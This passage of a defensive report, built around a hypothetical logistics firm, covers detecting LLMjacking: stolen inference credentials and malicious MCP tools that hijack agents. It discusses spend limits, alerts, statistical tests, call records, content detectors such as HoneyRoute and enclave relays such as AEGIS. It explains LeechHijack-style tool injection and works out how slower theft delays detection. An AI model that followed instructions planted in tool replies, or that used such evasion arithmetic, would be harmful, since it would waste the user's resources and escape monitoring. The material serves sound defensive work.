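Google contrasts LLMjacking with the "gradual resource consumption" of cryptojacking, as Muncaster reports. The bill of almost $1 million in its best-known case probably took longer than eight hours to build up, but a loss at that speed is a useful worst case:

$1,000,000 ÷ 480 minutes ≈ $2,100 a minute

If Tidewell checked its bill once a day, a thief could take the whole million and leave before anyone looked. More frequent checks reduce the loss a great deal:

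| Rate of theft | Most that a thief can take before a daily check | Before an hourly check | Before a check every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million in eight hours, then stops | $1 million | $125,000 | $10,400 |
| $100,000 a day, as in several of Google's cases | $100,000 | $4,200 | $350 |
| $41,000 a day, as at the Mexican software firm | $41,000 | $1,700 | $140 |
| $25 a day, a patient thief | $25 | $1 | 9 cents |

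The loss keeps growing while someone responds. If a Tidewell employee took 40 minutes to read an alert and revoke the credential, the worst-case loss with five-minute checks would rise from $10,400 to about $94,000. The system therefore has to block requests automatically.

Tidewell normally spends about $50 an hour over a ten-hour working day, so it sets a hard limit of $200 an hour. At the worst-case rate, a thief would reach the limit in about six seconds. The limit works only if the provider counts usage almost immediately. If the usage figures were an hour old, the thief could spend about $125,000 before the limit took effect.

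A hard limit can also stop legitimate work. If a port reopened after a strike and Tidewell's agents needed $300 an hour, they would use up their allowance in 40 minutes and sit idle for the other 20. Separate limits for each agent reduce the damage, because a thief who exhausts one agent's allowance leaves the others running. Google also recommends quotas for each model. A manager could raise a limit after checking where the requests come from, but Tidewell would need someone available at night to do it.

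The patient thief would never come close to the limit, adding only 5% to Tidewell's bill, or $9,125 over a year. The thieves in the Wiz case used even less before their calls surged. At five cents a call, their 14 to 120 daily calls would have cost between 70 cents and $6 a day.

### The first use of a new service

Tidewell's staff activate a new model service perhaps four times a year, and they record each decision in advance. An activation without a matching record triggers an alert, day or night. Because activations are rare, this check takes almost no effort and should produce very few false alarms. Tidewell can also let only two administrators activate services, so that an intruder with an ordinary employee's credential could not activate one.

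The same alert should cover new payment agreements. According to TechRadar, one intruder signed victims' accounts up for pay-as-you-go plans, chose premium models and then sent requests in bulk. The alert should also fire when someone creates a service account or removes prompt logging, since intruders have done both.

Antipov reports that Google also advises companies to watch for tiny test requests. Tidewell's agents write whole customs entries, so a request for a single token would be unusual. The same check would cause many false alarms at a company whose software requests one-word answers from a model.

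None of these alerts helps once a thief has a working credential for a service Tidewell already uses, or when a malicious tool hijacks an agent. To find those thefts, Tidewell has to look at what its agents do.

### How long it takes to notice an 18.62% rise

The average extra task in the LeechHijack experiments used 18.62% as many tokens as a normal session. A single session can't reveal a rise that small, because some shipments need several times as many tokens as others. An average over many sessions can, and the number needed is:

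n = ((z₁ + z₂) × s ÷ d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of token use as a share of the mean, and d is the rise to be found. The value of z₁ depends on how often the test may raise a false alarm, and z₂ on how often it should catch a real rise. For a one-sided test with 5% false alarms and a 90% chance of success, they are 1.645 and 1.282. If the standard deviation is 80% of the mean and Tidewell already knows its normal average, the result is:

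n = (2.927 × 0.80 ÷ 0.1862)² ≈ 158 sessions

If one in ten of Tidewell's sessions used the malicious tool, that would be 200 a day, and the test would need less than a day's data. Tidewell can reduce the number of sessions it needs by comparing similar jobs. If token use for one type of form had a standard deviation of only 40% of the mean, 40 sessions would be enough.

But a 5% false-alarm rate is too high for routine use. Testing each of the 12 tools once a week would produce about 31 false alarms a year. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would reduce these to fewer than one a year. It would also raise the number of sessions needed from 158 to about 353, which Tidewell would collect in two days.

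The calculation also assumes that the normal average stays the same. A new model version or a run of longer documents could easily raise token use by a fifth. Tidewell can guard against this by comparing sessions that use the tool with similar ones that don't, but it would then need about 316 sessions in each group, assuming the groups are of equal size.

A tool author can collect more answers before the test detects the added task if he is willing to collect them more slowly. If his tool added the task to only one session in ten, the average rise would shrink to 1.862%, and the test would need 15,800 sessions, or 79 days, to detect it. By then he would have about 1,580 answers instead of 158. At one session in 100, detection would take more than 21 years.

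### A record of what caused each model call

Token counts are so slow to reveal a tool that hijacks inference gradually because they combine the extra work it causes with everything else the agent does. Tidewell can separate the two by recording what triggered each model call. The cloud platform's log shows which account made the call, but only Tidewell's own agent software can record whether the call came right after an employee's request or a tool's reply.

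*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, a position paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), divides an agent's work into eight stages, from the user's first request to the final answer. It argues that companies should assume attacks will happen and record evidence at every stage where outside text can enter. For tool replies, this includes checking whether a field that should contain data contains an instruction instead. The paper proposes what to record but does not test how many attacks the records would reveal.

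A record for one Tidewell session might look like this:

| Model call | What came just before it | Tokens | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employee uploaded an invoice | 9,000 | Sent a product code to the tariff tool |
| 2 | The tariff tool replied | 12,000 | Sent 200 words to the tariff tool |
| 3 | The tariff tool replied again | 13,000 | Filled in the customs form |

A tariff lookup needs only a product code, so the 200 words in the second row look suspicious even to someone who can't read them. A short answer would not stand out this way, but the repeated call still might. If honest sessions repeat a lookup 5% of the time and a malicious tool adds a task to one session in ten, repeats rise to about 14.5%. A test of the repeat rate with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 90% chance of detection would need about 73 sessions, compared with 15,800 for token counts. If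 the tool adds a task to only one session in 100, the test would need about 4,900 sessions, or 24 days.

This advantage depends on the tool collecting its answers through an extra call, as LeechHijack normally does. The record also shows only the order of events. A model reads the whole conversation at once, so its next action may have been caused by something other than the latest tool reply, and an investigator would still need the text of the conversation to be sure.

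In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) examine who should be responsible for such checks. They divide the MCP ecosystem into six layers: the model, the host application, the client, the tool server, the network connection and the marketplaces that distribute tools. For each attack, they name the earliest layer that could prevent it and another that could limit the damage. Most of the existing defences they reviewed concentrate on tools, leaving gaps in the host application, the network and the supply chain.

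Their analysis supports keeping Tidewell's records in the host application, which receives both the employee's request and the tool's reply. A tool server handles only its own part of the session and may belong to the attacker. But a map of defences can't show how well any of them works. A company that buys a ready-made agent may also have to ask its supplier to add the records.

### Requests that don't fit the product

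Tidewell's agents have no reason to write love stories or solve chemistry problems, so an automatic check for unrelated work could reveal both stolen credentials and redirected agents. This is much easier with a narrow product, and the same check would be nearly useless at a company that gives its staff a general assistant.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, judge a batch of requests instead of one at a time. Their program converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

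MMD² = A + B − 2C

A is the average similarity between pairs of new requests, B is the average between pairs of past requests, and C is the average between a new request and a past one. The result is close to zero when the two groups resemble each other and grows as they diverge. The researchers set the threshold by comparing normal traffic with other normal traffic, so a company could use the method without any examples of theft.

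They tested it on 14 pairings of normal and attacking traffic and describe it as a strong baseline. The attackers in those tests were trying to copy a model, not use stolen access, but a reseller's customers would probably change Tidewell's traffic even more, because thousands of programming questions look nothing like invoices. However, one unrelated question among 10,000 sessions would barely alter the averages.

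To find that one session, Tidewell would have to judge each session separately, and most of its alarms would be wrong. If one session in 10,000 is hijacked, a million sessions contain 100 thefts. A detector with 90% sensitivity catches 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of clean sessions, it raises 9,999 false alarms:

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Tidewell would get about 20 false alarms a day and a correct one every five or six days. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, someone would spend more than three hours a day checking them.

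A second check can make the alarms manageable. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, both checks would flag 81 thefts and about 100 clean sessions. Nearly half of the alarms would then be correct, and Tidewell would get about one every three days. But it would miss 19 thefts in every 100 instead of ten. Two programs that read the same text would often make the same mistakes, so the record of repeated tool calls makes a better second check than another program that reads prompts.

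Checking content also reduces privacy. Tidewell's prompts contain its customers' names, addresses and the value of their cargo, and an employee may ask an agent about something personal. Tidewell can run the first check automatically and save only the text of flagged sessions, about 20 a day instead of 2,000. But deleting the rest would leave little evidence if the company discovered a theft months later. A sensible compromise would be to keep all the text in encrypted storage for a few weeks and require two people to approve any access. Tidewell should also tell its staff what it keeps.

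### What the provider can add

A provider can compare activity across customers. During the one-minute sweep in the Wiz case, each organisation would have seen a single small request, but a provider could have noticed one address using several unrelated customers' keys. Legitimate developer platforms also do this, so the provider would need a list of them.

Providers can also check the content of requests before a model answers them. *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) proposes a small detector that scores each request for seven types of risk, including harmful code and attempts to exhaust the service. The real model answers ordinary requests, and a decoy model answers suspicious ones. The provider then studies the suspicious requests to improve the detector.

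In Jin's main test, HoneyRoute caught 91.8% of malicious requests and added a median delay of 38 milliseconds. The test contained only 103 requests, and the reported precision implies that HoneyRoute also diverted about six of the 42 harmless ones. The paper also reports a false-alarm rate of zero at 95% detection. The two false-alarm figures can't both describe the same combined scores, so the zero probably comes from testing each type of risk separately.

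A larger test had about 600 attacks and 520 harmless requests. HoneyRoute missed 12 attacks, but its precision of 82% implies that it diverted roughly a quarter of the harmless requests. Llama Guard 4, a larger moderation model that needs more computing power, missed 47 attacks but raised far fewer false alarms.

HoneyRoute's mistakes would have affected security staff most. Its first version diverted 30% of legitimate questions about defending computer systems. After Jin trained a correction on 37 similar questions, the rate fell to 3.3%, or one of 30 test questions.

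Jin also flooded the system with 150 hostile requests alongside 100 ordinary ones. Diverting the flood cut the real model's token use by 97.8%, from 708,077 tokens to 15,351. This figure excludes the computing used by the decoy, which in these experiments ran a slightly larger model than the real one.

HoneyRoute would be less useful against someone who only wants free inference. Its best decoy gave equivalent answers to 92.9% of ordinary requests, which limits the harm to honest customers flagged by mistake but also gives a thief most of the inference he wanted. Many thieves would never reach the decoy, because HoneyRoute screens for harmful or disruptive content and a programmer with a resold key sends ordinary coding questions.

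Linking requests from different accounts looks more promising for relays. Given one request from an attacker who had changed identity, the system picked the right campaign out of 30 in 56.7% of attempts, compared with 3.3% by chance. With 150 campaigns, accuracy fell to 25%. This is too unreliable to justify closing an account, but it could help an investigator decide which accounts to compare.

### Sealing the relay

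If Tidewell reached its model through a relay, it would also have to trust the relay's operator with its prompts and its agents' commands. AEGIS, a system that Xie and colleagues presented in June 2026, removes most of that need. It handles the text inside a hardware enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. The customer's software sends a prompt only after checking that a signed fingerprint of the enclave's code matches the published code.

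The researchers tested four attacks by a dishonest operator: rewriting an agent's commands, substituting a malicious software package, attacking only under certain conditions, and stealing secrets from prompts. All four worked on an ordinary relay. AEGIS blocked them all and added about six milliseconds per request. Its protected part has only 851 lines of code, so outsiders can realistically inspect it. When the team planted ten security flaws, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

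AEGIS protects the customer from the relay but does not identify the customer to the provider. The relay's operator still chooses which account each request uses, so a relay using AEGIS could run on stolen accounts. The operator sees only usage data, such as token counts, and can no longer check prompts for misuse. An honest operator would have to leave that check to the provider, which still receives the text but not the customer's identity.

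Operators who profit from reading their customers' conversations have no reason to adopt AEGIS. Customers could refuse to use a relay that doesn't offer the check, but people looking for the cheapest tokens are unlikely to do so.

### No published test on real thefts

Nobody appears to have published a test of a detector on real LLMjacking traffic. HoneyRoute's tests used known jailbreaks, generated attacks and ordinary requests from one company. Read and McCarthy had logs of an actual theft but used them to reconstruct what happened, not to measure how well a detector would have caught it.

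Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, found no public labelled dataset of hostile language-model use and built a simulated one. The dataset includes campaigns that use many accounts, and it records the truth about each session separately from what a provider's safety team would know. Lee's detector had an AUPRC of 0.993 when judged against the truth, but only 0.313 when judged against the labels a safety team would have. AUPRC summarises how well a detector finds attacks without raising false alarms, and 1 is perfect.

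The high score shows that the detector could recover patterns in a simulation, but real thieves may behave differently. The low score is more relevant to a company like Tidewell. If its staff have never noticed a theft, their records will label stolen sessions as normal, and a detector that correctly flags one will appear to be wrong. Tidewell could reduce this problem by staging thefts in its own system. It could use a harmless test tool that adds unrelated questions, and have a colleague use an agent's credential from home. It would then have correct labels for those sessions, though its staff might not think of everything a real thief would do.
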